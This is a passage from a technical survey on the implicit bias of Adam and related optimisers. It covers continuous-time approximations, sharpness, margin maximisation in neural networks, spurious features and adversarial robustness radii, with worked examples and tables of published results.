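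Researchers disagree about how well these equations describe real training. Malladi and colleagues simulated their equations on common vision and language tasks and closely matched the test accuracy of the actual optimisers. Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues argue that those equations are accurate mainly near minima, and report that their own followed the optimisers more closely on several kinds of network. Malladi and colleagues also prove that no equation of this type exists for their example when the noise is much smaller than the gradient, so the stochastic limit cannot cover every stage of training.

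### How finite steps change the flow

Step sizes used in practice are not close to zero. Backward error analysis accounts for this by constructing a different flow that passes closer to the optimiser's actual steps.

For gradient descent the calculation is short. Let H be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Over a time η, gradient flow moves the weights by −η∇L + (η²/2)H∇L, up to smaller terms, while gradient descent moves them by −η∇L. A flow that matches gradient descent therefore needs an extra −(η/2)H∇L in its velocity. This is the negative gradient of (η/4)‖∇L‖₂², so gradient descent approximately follows gradient flow on

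L(w) + (η/4) ‖∇L(w)‖₂²

For L(w) = w²/2 and η = 0.1, one step of gradient descent multiplies w by 0.9. Over the same interval, gradient flow multiplies it by 0.9048 and the corrected flow by 0.9003. Barrett and Dherin, who published this correction in 2021, interpret the term it adds to the flow as an implicit penalty on large gradients.

Cattaneo, Klusowski and Shigida (2023), in *On the Implicit Bias of Adam*, did the same for Adam. With full batches, and while every gradient coordinate is much larger than √ε (they put ε inside the square root), Adam approximately follows

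dwₖ/dt = −(1/|∂L/∂wₖ|) × ∂/∂wₖ [ L + ηC ‖∇L‖₁ ]

C = β1/(1 − β1) − β2/(1 − β2)

The two fractions in C are the average ages, in steps, of the gradients in m and v. A positive C penalises the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, and a negative C makes that norm harder to reduce.

| β1 | β2 | C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.999 | −990 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | −10 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 90 |

Suppose a weight's gradient shrinks by 0.01% per step. At the default settings, old gradients then make √v about 12% larger than the current gradient, but m only 0.1% larger, and the weight moves by about 0.90η. If the gradient instead grows by 0.01% per step, the weight moves by about 1.09η. So Adam takes smaller steps in coordinates where the gradient is shrinking and larger steps where it is growing. With β1 well above β2 the effect would reverse, but Ma and colleagues found that training usually diverges with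 such settings.

The stability constant changes the picture late in training. In the full formula, the gradient norm becomes Σₖ √(gₖ² + ε), which Cattaneo and colleagues call the perturbed one-norm, and the coefficient for weight k becomes

(η/2) [ (1 + β1)/(1 − β1) − (1 + β2)/(1 − β2) × gₖ²/(gₖ² + ε) ]

At the default β1 and β2, this becomes positive once the weight's gradient falls below about 0.098√ε, or about 10⁻⁵ for ε = 10⁻⁸. When all gradients are far below √ε, the correction does not depend on β2 and penalises the squared ℓ2 norm of the gradient, as it does for gradient descent with momentum.

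Cattaneo and colleagues suggest that this may help explain reports that Adam finds sharper minima than SGD and generalises worse. If every weight may move by up to s, the loss can rise by about s‖∇L‖₁, so the ℓ1 norm of the gradient is a rough measure of sharpness. But this measure is zero at every minimiser, no matter how sharp, so it is more informative about the path than about the endpoint.

Cattaneo and colleagues tested the idea by training a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR10 with full-batch Adam for at least two to three thousand epochs. With β1 = 0.99, raising β2 increased the perturbed norm and lowered test accuracy. With β2 = 0.999, raising β1 reduced the norm and improved accuracy. Smaller convolutional networks and vision transformers gave similar results. The direction of these effects matches the theory, but β1 and β2 also affect how stable training is, so the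 experiments don't establish that the correction caused the change in accuracy. Cattaneo and colleagues also point out that Adam often generalises better than SGD on transformers.

The theorem behind the approximation requires four bounded derivatives of the loss, which excludes ReLU networks, and its error bound grows without limit as ε goes to zero. The correction is also first-order, which makes sense only if the gradient changes little over the memory of v. At η = 0.001 and β2 = 0.999, the coefficient ηC is −0.99, which is not obviously small. Cattaneo and colleagues found the approximation close to Adam's actual weights on handwritten digits, but they used β2 = 0.95.

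### Sharpness near a set of minimisers

A large network usually has a connected set of minimisers. An optimiser with noisy gradients takes on the order of 1/η steps, up to logarithms, to reach this set. It then keeps drifting along the set, taking about 1/η² steps to move a noticeable distance. The limits described so far cover only the first of these periods.

Li, Wen and Lyu (2025), in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness*, worked out where Adam drifts. Their clearest result is for label noise, meaning that every step adds fresh random noise to the target values. In that setting, earlier work had shown that SGD reduces the trace of the Hessian, the sum of its diagonal entries. Adam with ε = 0 reduces the sum of their square roots:

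SGD: Σₖ Hₖₖ    Adam: Σₖ √Hₖₖ

Noise makes the weights jitter around the valley floor, and jitter raises the average loss more where the valley is narrow. The result is a small average push towards wider parts. Under label noise, SGD's jitter weighs the curvature of every coordinate equally, so the push follows the negative gradient of Σ Hₖₖ. For Adam, v settles in proportion to Hₖₖ, because label noise makes the variance of the gradient proportional to the Hessian. Dividing by √v scales the contribution of coordinate k by 1/√Hₖₖ, and the push follows

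−Σₖ ∇Hₖₖ / √Hₖₖ = −2 ∇ Σₖ √Hₖₖ

The two measures can rank minimisers differently. For example, one minimiser might have diagonal entries (4, 0) and another (1.5, 1.5). The traces are 4 and 3, so SGD favours the second. The sums of square roots are 2 and about 2.45, so Adam favours the first. Adam's bias allows a few large curvatures if the others are close to zero.

Li and colleagues prove that wherever the drift stops, Σ √Hₖₖ has zero slope along the valley, which does not make it a minimum. They assume a smooth loss, a well-behaved valley at finite distance, β1 of at most 0.9 or another fixed number below 1, and 1 − β2 proportional to η². Neither β1 nor the exact ratio of 1 − β2 to η² affects the stopping condition. With a positive ε, each term becomes

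√Hₖₖ − (ε/√α) log(1 + √(αHₖₖ)/ε)

where α measures the strength of the label noise. For large ε this is nearly proportional to Hₖₖ, so Adam goes back to reducing the same quantity as SGD.

Whether Adam's preference helps depends on the task. Li and colleagues trained a linear model with 10,000 coefficients, only 50 of which were nonzero in the ground truth. They wrote each coefficient as wₖ = aₖ² − bₖ² and trained aₖ and bₖ. At a minimiser, the diagonal entries of the Hessian are 4aₖ² and 4bₖ². The flattest solutions have at least one of aₖ and bₖ equal to zero, so SGD's measure becomes 4 Σ |wₖ| and Adam's becomes 2 Σ √|wₖ|. Adam's measure favours sparse solutions more strongly. As the training set grew, Adam's test loss dropped abruptly towards zero at about 420 examples, while SGD's fell more gradually.

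The second task was to recover a low-rank matrix from a product of two or five trained matrices. Adam reached a smaller Σ √Hₖₖ than SGD but a larger trace, and its test error was higher at a similar training error. A small trace is known to favour low-rank solutions here, while Σ √Hₖₖ has no such link. Σ √Hₖₖ also depends on the choice of coordinates, so rotating the weight space changes it but not the trace.

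These results are compatible with those of Cattaneo and colleagues, who describe full-batch training over a shorter period and measure sharpness by the size of the gradient. Li and colleagues describe a later stage, in which noise drives the movement and sharpness means curvature. Adam could be biased against regions with smaller gradients while the loss is falling and still drift towards regions with lower curvature, by a measure specific to Adam, once it is near a minimum.

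### Training at the edge of stability

All of these descriptions need steps small enough for the optimiser to stay near a smooth curve or near the valley floor. On a quadratic loss with curvature h, gradient descent multiplies w by 1 − ηh at each step, so it oscillates with growing size once h exceeds 2/η. This threshold is the edge of stability. For Adam, the relevant curvature is that of the Hessian after dividing each row by that weight's √v̂ + ε. If v̂ stays constant, the threshold for the largest eigenvalue of this rescaled Hessian is

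2(1 + β1) / ((1 − β1)η)

which is 38/η when β1 = 0.9.

Adam can reach the edge of stability without any change in the Hessian, because √v̂ shrinks as the gradients do. With η = 0.001, the threshold for curvature divided by √v̂ is 38,000, so a direction with curvature 1 reaches it when √v̂ falls to about 2.6 × 10⁻⁵. Ma and colleagues show that RMSProp cannot settle at a minimiser with curvature h unless η is below about 2ε/h. On the loss w²/2, RMSProp ends up alternating between η/2 and −η/2, while sign-descent flow reaches the minimum and stops.

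In their network experiments, Adam's behaviour late in training depended on β1 and β2. When the two were close, the loss oscillated quickly by small amounts. At the default values it repeatedly spiked and then recovered, with both full batches and batches of 1,000 images. Cattaneo and colleagues avoided such settings in their own experiments because a smooth flow is unlikely to describe them. They cite work by Cohen and colleagues from 2021 and 2022 as evidence that large-batch training often runs near the edge of stability, where they say it is unclear whether their assumption of bounded derivatives holds.

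The logistic loss is a partial exception, because its curvature shrinks as the loss falls. Even so, sign descent keeps oscillating in any coordinate whose gradient stays near zero. The margin proofs for finite steps allow for this oscillation because they don't assume a smooth path.

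## What Adam favours in neural networks

The theorems for homogeneous networks follow the same pattern as those for linear classifiers. Steepest descent in any norm leads to KKT points of that norm's margin problem. Adam with ε = 0 leads to KKT points of the ℓ∞ problem if the network is smooth, while adaptive methods with a positive ε eventually lead to KKT points of the ℓ2 problem. But a network's margin problem can have many KKT points, and these may give quite different classifiers. On some data, which one training reaches depends on the features the neurons learn early on, and Adam and gradient descent also differ in which features those are.

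### Steepest descent in any norm

*Flavors of Margin* extends Lyu and Li's theorem about gradient flow and the ℓ2-margin to the continuous-time version of steepest descent in any norm, on homogeneous networks of any depth, including ReLU networks. The only condition on training is that the exponential loss, summed over the examples, falls below 1 at some point, at which the network classifies every example correctly. From then on, a smoothed margin in the algorithm's own norm never decreases. Any limit point of the weights' direction is the direction of a KKT point of that norm's margin-maximisation problem. An earlier version of the paper covered only norms whose square is smooth, which excluded the ℓ∞ norm and therefore sign descent.

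The first part has a short proof. The smoothed margin is

log(1/loss) / ‖θ‖ᴸ

where L is the network's degree of homogeneity. Let G be the dual norm of the loss gradient and sᵢ the score of example i. Steepest descent moves the weights at speed G, measured in its own norm, and the loss falls at rate G². Homogeneity gives θ·∇f(xᵢ; θ) = L f(xᵢ; θ), so

‖θ‖ G ≥ −θ·∇loss = L Σᵢ exp(−sᵢ) sᵢ ≥ L × loss × log(1/loss)

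The first inequality follows from the definition of the dual norm, and the last holds because no score is below log(1/loss). The numerator of the smoothed margin grows at a relative rate of G²/(loss × log(1/loss)), which is therefore at least LG/‖θ‖. The norm of the weights cannot grow faster than the weights move, so the denominator grows at a relative rate of at most LG/‖θ‖, and the smoothed margin never decreases.

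The proof works only when the margin and the algorithm use the same norm. It shows that sign descent steadily raises the smoothed ℓ∞-margin, but not how the ℓ2-margin changes during training.

The KKT points also look different. In the ℓ2 problem, the weights equal a weighted sum of the network's gradients on the examples with a score of exactly 1. In the ℓ∞ problem, write q for such a sum:

q = Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ ∇f(xᵢ; θ)

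An entry of q must now be zero unless the matching weight has the largest absolute value in the whole network, and a nonzero entry must have the same sign as its weight. This replaces the requirement that the weights equal q. In the earlier two-example dataset, sign descent favours the weights (1, 0.6, 1). These weights satisfy the condition when λ₁ is four times λ₂, which makes q proportional to (7, 0, 0.5). The first and third weights are equal although their entries of q differ by a factor of 14, and the second weight is 0.6 although its entry is zero.

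### A positive ε leads to the ℓ2 problem

*The Implicit Bias for Adaptive Optimization Algorithms on Homogeneous Neural Networks*, by contrast, proved that Adam without momentum leads to KKT points of the ℓ2 problem, as gradient descent does. Gronich and Vardi attribute this result to the positive stability constant used in that analysis.

Each entry of the loss gradient is at most a constant times ‖θ‖ᴸ⁻¹ times the loss. As training continues, ‖θ‖ᴸ⁻¹ grows, but the loss shrinks much faster, so the gradients tend to zero. As in the linear case, ε then dominates the denominator in Adam's update, and the update becomes an ordinary gradient step.

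This limit was already far out of reach for linear classifiers, and it is probably further away for networks. Changing the direction of the weights substantially takes roughly as much movement as doubling them. If the loss is 10⁻⁸, doubling the weights of a linear classifier doubles the scores and lowers the loss to about 10⁻¹⁶. In a two-layer ReLU network the scores quadruple and the loss falls to about 10⁻³², and in a four-layer network it falls to about 10⁻¹²⁸. Under gradient-like steps the loss falls only about as fast as 1/t, so no real training run reaches these values. Later work, including that of Gronich and Vardi, therefore sets ε to zero.

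### Adam with ε = 0 on smooth networks

Gronich and Vardi analyse the continuous-time version of full-batch Adam that keeps both running averages, with a step size η(t) that changes over time. For two classes and the logistic or exponential loss, they proved that the weights converge to the direction of a KKT point of the ℓ∞ problem under these conditions:

- The network is homogeneous of degree L, and its output has a continuous gradient with respect to the weights.
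- The step size never increases, has an infinite integral, and shrinks faster than t^(1/L − 1).
- β1 is at most β2.
- The direction of the weights converges, and the margin in the limiting direction is positive.
- The weights eventually stay away from zero, and at the very start of training every entry of the gradient does too.

The second condition keeps the gradient from changing much over the memory of Adam's averages. With step sizes t^(−a), the weights grow like t^(1−a) and the scores like t^(L(1−a)). The gradient shrinks at a relative rate of about t^(L−1−aL), which tends to zero only if a is greater than 1 − 1/L. The infinite integral also requires a to be at most 1. So a must be above 0.5 and at most 1 for a two-layer ReLU network, where L = 2, and above 0.9 and at most 1 for a network of degree 10. Steps of 1/t are allowed at any depth, but the weights then grow only like log t.

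The fourth condition assumes that the direction converges, which a complete theory would prove. Ji and Telgarsky proved this for gradient flow, but nobody has a corresponding result for Adam. A positive limiting margin is a milder assumption, since it only rules out a network that fits every example while its margin shrinks to zero.

Adam's update is a ratio of two averages, so it is not steepest descent in any norm. Gronich and Vardi therefore define a looser class, approximate steepest descent. Pick a positive rate ν(t) and let N(t) be its integral, a budget for how far the weights may have moved. The path must then satisfy three requirements:

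- N(t) grows without bound.
- The norm of the weights is eventually at most about R times N(t), for some constant R.
- Per unit of budget, the loss eventually falls at least as fast, up to a vanishing error, as it would under exact steepest descent.

If R is at most 1 and the direction converges with a positive margin, the limit is a KKT point. Roughly, the norm of the weights stays within the budget, yet every unit of the budget has lowered the loss as much as possible. The weights must therefore align with the negative gradient, meaning that −θ·∇loss approaches ‖θ‖ times the dual norm of the gradient. The negative gradient is a weighted sum of the vectors yᵢ∇f(xᵢ; θ), and late in training only the examples with the smallest scores contribute much to it, so aligning with it is the same as satisfying the KKT condition.

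For Adam, the budget is the integral of the step size. Gronich and Vardi check the third requirement by splitting the weights into two groups. For weights whose gradient entry is larger in magnitude than a small fraction s of the gradient's ℓ1 norm, m/√v approaches the sign of the gradient. The other weights have little influence because m/√v is bounded and the magnitudes of their gradient entries add up to at most the product of s, the number of weights and the ℓ1 norm. Since s can be arbitrarily small, the loss falls as fast in the limit as under sign descent. For the second requirement, they adapt Zhang and colleagues' bound on a weight's average move. Without this bound, R could exceed 1 and the proof would fail.

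The theorem does not cover ReLU networks because their gradients jump. In a smooth network, if the direction of the weights converges, so does the suitably rescaled gradient of the output on each example. In a ReLU network, a neuron can end up exactly at its threshold on some training example and keep switching on and off. Adam's averages then mix gradients from both sides of the jump. Exact steepest descent avoids this problem because it does not average past gradients.

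The theorem extends to ReLU networks in which the rescaled gradients converge, for instance because every neuron eventually stays on or off for each example. Gronich and Vardi say it is unclear when this happens, and it appeared not to happen in their ReLU runs.

Muon is an optimiser that replaces each layer's averaged gradient matrix with an orthogonalised version. The same paper proves that, under similar conditions, Muon leads to KKT points of a margin problem in which the norm of the weights is the largest spectral norm of any layer.

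### Which margins trained networks reach

Gronich and Vardi tested the theory by training two-layer networks to tell even from odd digits on 2,048 MNIST images. They used both ReLU and squared ReLU, max(0, z)², which is smooth enough for the theorem. Training continued until the loss reached 10⁻⁸, with step sizes proportional to t^(−0.8). They set ε to 10⁻²⁰ so that it stayed negligible throughout. The results were averaged over ten random seeds.

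Normalised gradient descent reached the largest ℓ2-margin, with or without momentum. Adam and Signum (sign descent with momentum) reached the largest ℓ∞-margins, and Muon reached the largest margin in its own norm. This also held for ReLU, even though the extra condition seemed to fail. A four-layer ReLU network trained to tell cats from aeroplanes on 4,096 CIFAR10 images showed the same pattern for the optimisers tested. In both experiments Signum reached a larger ℓ∞-margin than Adam, which Gronich and Vardi expected because Signum stays closer to sign descent.

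They also checked whether the direction of the weights converges. In the digit experiment, the cosine similarity between the current and final weights stayed above 0.99 throughout the second half of training for every optimiser. This is weaker evidence of convergence than it looks, because with step sizes proportional to t^(−0.8), the steps in the second half of a run add up to only about 15% of those in the first half. If the weights grew in proportion to the steps in the first half, then moved by another 15% of their length at right angles to their previous direction in the second, the cosine similarity would still be 0.989.

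### Features learned earlier in training

The margin problem does not always determine which classifier a network learns. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, study a dataset on which gradient descent and Adam find different boundaries. They point out that in a separable version of the dataset, the linear and nonlinear classifiers are both KKT points of both the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ problems. The theorems above therefore allow either optimiser to reach either classifier.

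The inputs have two informative coordinates. With one of their choices of parameters, the negative class is a Gaussian cluster centred at (−0.375, 0), and the positive class consists of two clusters centred at (0.225, 0.3) and (0.225, −0.3). The vertical line x₁ = 0 separates the centres. When the noise is low, the best boundary is a line with a bend at the origin,

2x₁ + |x₂| = 0

which wraps around the negative cluster.

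Vasudeva and colleagues use sign descent as a stand-in for Adam. They analyse a two-layer ReLU network with output weights fixed at +1 or −1, infinitely many training examples and a linear loss, −y f(x). Under this loss, every example keeps the same influence throughout training, so each neuron moves independently of the others. This resembles the alignment phase in Min and Vidal's work, but lasts for the whole of training.

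Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 and a neuron with a positive output weight points at 45° to the first axis. All three clusters push its first coordinate up. The two positive clusters push its second coordinate in opposite directions, and the one that activates the neuron more often pushes slightly harder. The resulting push is about three times as strong in the first coordinate as in the second, so it points at 18° to the axis. Gradient descent moves the neuron's weights in that direction, which turns the neuron towards the axis. Once the neuron reaches 18°, the push points at about 9°, so the neuron keeps turning until it no longer depends on x₂.

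Sign descent discards the sizes and moves both coordinates equally, so the neuron stays at 45°. For a neuron with a negative output weight the second push is reversed. Its second coordinate moves back and forth around zero while the first keeps falling, and the neuron ends up along (−1, 0). Half of the positive neurons start on each side of the axis, so in a wide network the output becomes proportional to

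max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂) − 2 max(0, −x₁)

which is zero on the bent line 3x₁ + |x₂| = 0. Under gradient flow the boundary is x₁ = 0. The distance from the boundary to the nearest cluster centre is 0.225 for gradient flow, 0.308 for sign descent and 0.335 for the best low-noise boundary.

For these centres, the proof that sign descent finds the bent boundary requires very small initial weights and a noise level between 0.2 and 0.375. Vasudeva and colleagues also prove that the bent boundary makes fewer errors than the straight one, but with equal noise in both coordinates that proof requires a noise level of at most 0.1875, so no noise level satisfies both proofs. Calculating the errors directly at a noise level of 0.3 gives about 15.1% for the bent boundary and 16.6% for the straight one, so the advantage extends into the range covered by the sign descent proof.

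In a version of the data without noise, Vasudeva and colleagues could also analyse Adam with β1 and β2 close to 1. For the same centres, 59% of the neurons with positive output weights still depend on x₂ under both Adam and sign descent, compared with 30% under gradient descent. This contrast is weaker than the one with noise.

The difference also appeared in training with the logistic loss on finite samples. Adam's boundary was closer to the optimal one, and its accuracy on new inputs was 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points higher. With batches of 50 examples, Adam's boundary bent less than with the full batch but still more than SGD's.

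### Tests with misleading features

A network that relies on the simplest available feature can fail when that feature stops matching the label. Vasudeva and colleagues compared SGD and Adam on several datasets with a simple spurious feature, which usually matches the correct label in training but does not define it.

In the first experiment, a two-layer network separates the digit 0 from the digits 1 and 2. A coloured patch in the corner also indicates the class during training, but the colours are swapped at test time. In the second experiment, a ResNet-18 image classifier has to tell cars from trucks in the lower half of an image, while a handwritten 0 or 1 in the upper half matches the label 95% of the time.

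The other four are standard benchmarks on which they fine-tuned pretrained models. In Waterbirds the background correlates with the type of bird, and in CelebA gender correlates with hair colour. In MultiNLI negation words correlate with contradiction between two sentences, and in CivilComments mentions of a demographic group correlate with toxicity. For every test except the first, the table gives accuracy on the worst group, the combination of label and spurious feature on which the model does worst.

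| Test | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, patch colours swapped | 66.6% | 86.0% |
| Cars and trucks, original images | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| Cars and trucks, digit blacked out | 1.7% | 20.6% |
| Cars and trucks, last layer retrained on balanced data | 71.0% | 84.7% |
| Waterbirds | 72.0 ± 0.9% | 73.4 ± 2.6% |
| CelebA | 67.6 ± 3.1% | 68.2 ± 2.7% |
| MultiNLI | 54.4 ± 1.6% | 67.2 ± 1.9% |
| CivilComments | 43.7 ± 4.2% | 69.6 ± 2.2% |

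On the coloured digits, the SGD network made the same prediction as a linear classifier on 95.5% of test images and the Adam network on 84%, which fits the theory. In the car and truck test, retraining the last layer shows how much the earlier layers have learned about the vehicles, and they had learned more with Adam. When the digit matched the label 99% of the time, worst-group accuracy on the original images was near zero for both optimisers, but after retraining it was 71.4% for Adam and 60.4% for SGD.

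The benchmark results are less clear. The differences on Waterbirds and CelebA are within the error bars. On CivilComments, SGD's average accuracy was also about 11 points lower, so SGD may have trained the language model badly. MultiNLI is better evidence, because average accuracy differed by less than 2 points while worst-group accuracy differed by 13. Learning rates could also matter. In the car and truck test, Vasudeva and colleagues trained SGD from random weights at an initial rate of 0.001, which is low for SGD.

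A further test, on artificial binary data, did include a search over learning rates. In this data, one coordinate agrees with the label 90% of the time, and a complicated function of eight other coordinates always agrees with it. Adam reached 97.9% accuracy and SGD 89.6%. With a different random initialisation, the accuracies were closer, at 97.3% and 95.6%. The training curves for the first initialisation show that both networks relied on the single coordinate early in training, and that the network trained with Adam later largely stopped relying on it while the one trained with SGD did not.

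A preference for simple features can help when new inputs resemble the training data, and Vasudeva and colleagues do not claim that richer features are always better.

### AdamW and an explicit bound on the weights

AdamW's extra shrinking of the weights is called weight decay. If ρ is its strength, the update is

w ← (1 − ηρ) w − η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

The last term moves a weight by at most about η per step on average, while the decay pulls it back by ηρ|w|. The two balance when |w| = 1/ρ, so no weight can stay above that size. If Adam's part is close to sign descent, a weight can stop moving only where its gradient is zero or where it is at the bound and the gradient pushes it outwards. These are the KKT conditions for minimising the loss subject to ‖w‖∞ ≤ 1/ρ. Xie and Li proved that, for smooth losses, the points AdamW approaches are KKT points of a problem of this kind.

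The ℓ∞ norm thus appears as an explicit constraint, and the weights stay finite. The link to the margin returns when the decay is weak. Let B = 1/ρ, let n be the number of training examples and let γ be the largest possible ℓ∞-margin of a homogeneous network. Some network within the bound has an exponential loss of at most n exp(−γBᴸ), so the best one gives every example a score of at least γBᴸ − log n. Its ℓ∞-margin is therefore at least

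γ − log(n) / Bᴸ

This applies to the constrained problem's global minimum, and a KKT point can be worse.

In practice most weights probably never come near the bound. Under sign descent with weight decay and a constant step size, a weight equals −1/ρ times a running average of its gradient's sign over roughly the last 1/(ηρ) steps. At η = 0.001 and ρ = 0.1, the bound is 10 and the average covers about 10,000 steps. A weight of 0.1 then means that its gradient was negative on only 50.5% of those steps.

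## What a margin in weight space says about changes to the input

Full-batch Adam with ε = 0 maximises the ℓ∞-margin on separable data, because late in training it behaves like sign descent. For a linear classifier, a large ℓ∞-margin means robustness to ℓ1 perturbations, but the classifier can still have very little robustness to ℓ∞ perturbations, which change every coordinate of the input a little. For neural networks, both kinds of margin give lower bounds on the robust radius, but these bounds are too loose to show which optimiser's network is more robust.

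### The robust radius of a linear classifier

Suppose a linear classifier with weights w gives the correct label y to an input x, so that its score y w·x is positive. Adding δ to the input changes the score by y w·δ. Among all δ of size r in some norm, the largest possible drop in the score is r‖w‖*, where ‖w‖* is the dual norm of the weights. This is just the definition of the dual norm. The prediction reaches the decision boundary when the drop equals the score, so

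robust radius at x = y w·x / ‖w‖*

The smallest radius over the training set is therefore a normalised margin, with the weights measured in the dual norm:

| Norm of the perturbation | Robust radius | Optimiser that maximises the smallest radius |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | score / ‖w‖∞ | sign descent, and full-batch Adam with ε = 0 |
| ℓ2 | score / ‖w‖₂ | gradient descent |
| ℓ∞ | score / ‖w‖₁ | coordinate descent |

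Coordinate descent is another name for steepest descent in the ℓ1 norm.

In *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021) derived this correspondence for steepest descent by combining a known result from robust optimisation with the theorem of Gunasekar and colleagues. They also checked it on synthetic separable data with more dimensions than examples, where sign descent found the classifier most robust to ℓ1 perturbations and coordinate descent found the one most robust to ℓ∞ perturbations. The differences between the methods grew with the ratio of dimensions to examples.

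The swap occurs because the attacker's best change to the input depends on which norm limits it. With a fixed ℓ1 budget, the attacker does the most damage by putting the whole change on the coordinate with the largest weight. The best defence is to have no weight much larger than the others, which sign descent achieves. With an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker can change every coordinate by the full amount, so the damage is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, and spreading the weight over many coordinates increases it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise notes that the small effects of individual coordinates on a linear score can together exceed the margin.

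A classifier's bias term is often treated as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1. The correspondence is then no longer exact, because the optimiser counts the bias in the norm although no attacker can change that input. The claim about Adam also requires full batches. With one example per step, the relevant norm is generally the weighted ℓ2 norm from *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, with a weight Mₖ on each coordinate. Its dual is √(Σₖ δₖ²/Mₖ), so this version of Adam is most robust to changes measured in a norm that gives less weight to coordinates where the training inputs are large.

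### One training example in 101 dimensions

Take a single training example with label +1,

z = (1, 0.1, 0.1, ..., 0.1)

with one strong coordinate and a hundred weak ones. Starting from zero weights, gradient descent moves along z and sign descent moves along (1, 1, ..., 1). Coordinate descent changes only the first weight. The formula gives these radii:

| Weights | Found by | ℓ1 radius | ℓ2 radius | ℓ∞ radius |
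|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.1, ..., 0.1) | gradient descent | 2 | 1.414 | 0.182 |
| (1, 1, ..., 1) | sign descent | 11 | 1.095 | 0.109 |
| (1, 0, ..., 0) | coordinate descent | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Sign descent has by far the largest ℓ1 radius and the smallest ℓ∞ radius. If an attacker lowers every coordinate by 0.109, the strong coordinate is still 0.891, but each weak one falls to about −0.009. Sign descent gives every coordinate the same weight, so the hundred weak coordinates together cancel the strong one.

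In d dimensions, ‖w‖₁ is at most d‖w‖∞, so a classifier with ℓ∞-margin γ has an ℓ∞ radius of at least γ/d on the training set. Here γ is 11 and d is 101, so the radius of 11/101 is the smallest possible for this margin.

With a single training example, sign descent is never more robust than gradient descent to ℓ∞ perturbations. Its radius is ‖z‖₁/d and gradient descent's is ‖z‖₂²/‖z‖₁, which is at least as large because ‖z‖₁² ≤ d‖z‖₂². With two examples, sign descent can be more robust. Suppose the inputs are (−1, 3, 0) and (1, 1, 2), both with label +1. Gradient descent converges to the direction (1, 5, 4), which has an ℓ∞ radius of 1.4. Sign descent from zero moves along (0, 1, 1), which has an ℓ∞ radius of 1.5, the largest possible for a linear classifier on these data. Each optimiser is guaranteed the largest radius only in its own dual norm, and which one has the larger radius in other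 norms depends on the data.

### A problem where Adam ignores the useful feature

Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017), in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, constructed a classification problem on which gradient descent makes no errors on new inputs and Adam labels all of them positive. They used the squared loss, ½‖Xw − y‖₂², where the rows of X are the training inputs and y contains the labels. The features are:

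- The first feature equals the label.
- The second and third features equal 1 for every example.
- Each example also has private features, which are 1 for that example and 0 for all others. A positive example has one of these and a negative example has five.

Only the first feature helps with new inputs. More than half of the training labels are positive.

From zero weights, the first gradient is −u, where u = Xᵀy. For these data, the weights sign(u) give every positive example a score of 4 and every negative example a score of −4, so the gradient at weights λ sign(u) is (4λ − 1)u. This is always a multiple of u, and dividing each coordinate by the size of its past gradients leaves a multiple of sign(u). Adam, RMSProp and AdaGrad therefore all stay on the line through sign(u) and converge to sign(u)/4, which fits every label exactly.

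The first three weights are then equal. A new input has private features that never appeared in training, so only these three weights affect its output, which is (y + 2)/4. The output is 0.75 for a positive input and 0.25 for a negative one, so the classifier labels both positive. If positive labels are only slightly more common than negative ones, the classifier's error rate is close to one half.

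Gradient descent started from zero reaches the solution with the smallest ℓ2 norm. With 60 positive and 40 negative examples, that solution gives the first feature a weight of 0.97, the two constant features 0.013 each, and each private feature about 0.008 or −0.012. It classifies every new input correctly.

Khoury (2020), in *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, asked how robust the two classifiers are on new inputs that they label correctly. Write n₊ and n₋ for the numbers of positive and negative training examples. The adaptive solution has equal-sized weights on 3 + n₊ + 5n₋ features, so its radii on a positive input are

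ℓ2: 3 / √(3 + n₊ + 5n₋)    ℓ∞: 3 / (3 + n₊ + 5n₋)

Both tend to zero as the training set grows. For gradient descent, the ℓ2 radius tends to 1 and the ℓ∞ radius to 1/4. Khoury's printed formula for the first of these four radii gives a value about 8% larger for the class sizes below, but that value shrinks at the same rate.

| Training examples | Adaptive, ℓ2 | Adaptive, ℓ∞ | Gradient descent, ℓ2 | Gradient descent, ℓ∞ |
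|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 positive, 40 negative | 0.185 | 0.011 | 1.01 or 0.96 | 0.26 or 0.24 |
| 600 positive, 400 negative | 0.059 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

Where the table has two values, the first is for positive inputs and the second for negative ones.

This result is expected given the dual norm, though Khoury calls it surprising because one might expect a solution with a small ℓ∞ norm to resist ℓ∞ perturbations. The adaptive solution does have the larger ℓ1 radius on positive inputs, 3 compared with about 1, regardless of the number of training examples.

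Neither method finds the classifier (1, 0, ..., 0), which makes no errors and has a radius of 1 in all three norms. Gradient descent from zero cannot reach it, because the weights it learns are always a combination of the training inputs and so are nonzero on some private features. Coordinate descent would find it immediately, since the first feature always has the largest gradient.

*Dissecting Adam* (2017) argues that this problem comes from the sign, not necessarily from adapting the step size to each weight. It describes an adaptive method, M-SVAG, whose first step is a gradient descent step. The argument of Wilson and colleagues therefore doesn't apply to M-SVAG, though this doesn't prove that the method finds a good solution.

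The choice of squared loss matters little in this example. Every positive training example has an ℓ1 norm of 4, so no classifier can have an ℓ∞-margin above 4. Up to rescaling, sign(u) is the only choice of weights on the training features that reaches 4. By the theorem of Zhang and colleagues, full-batch Adam with ε = 0 and the logistic loss therefore converges to the same direction as with the squared loss. Gradient descent's direction is also unchanged, because the smallest-norm solution puts every training example exactly on the margin and satisfies the KKT conditions for the largest ℓ2-margin. Adam's limit under the logistic loss stays the same even when most training labels are negative, in which case the resulting classifier would be wrong on most new inputs.

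### Input patterns that the training data never contain

The private features in the last example appear in the training set, but sign descent can also put weight on patterns that are absent from the data, as Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023) show in *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*. Their motivation is that natural images contain little high-frequency detail, and that removing much of it from the training images barely affects a network's accuracy.

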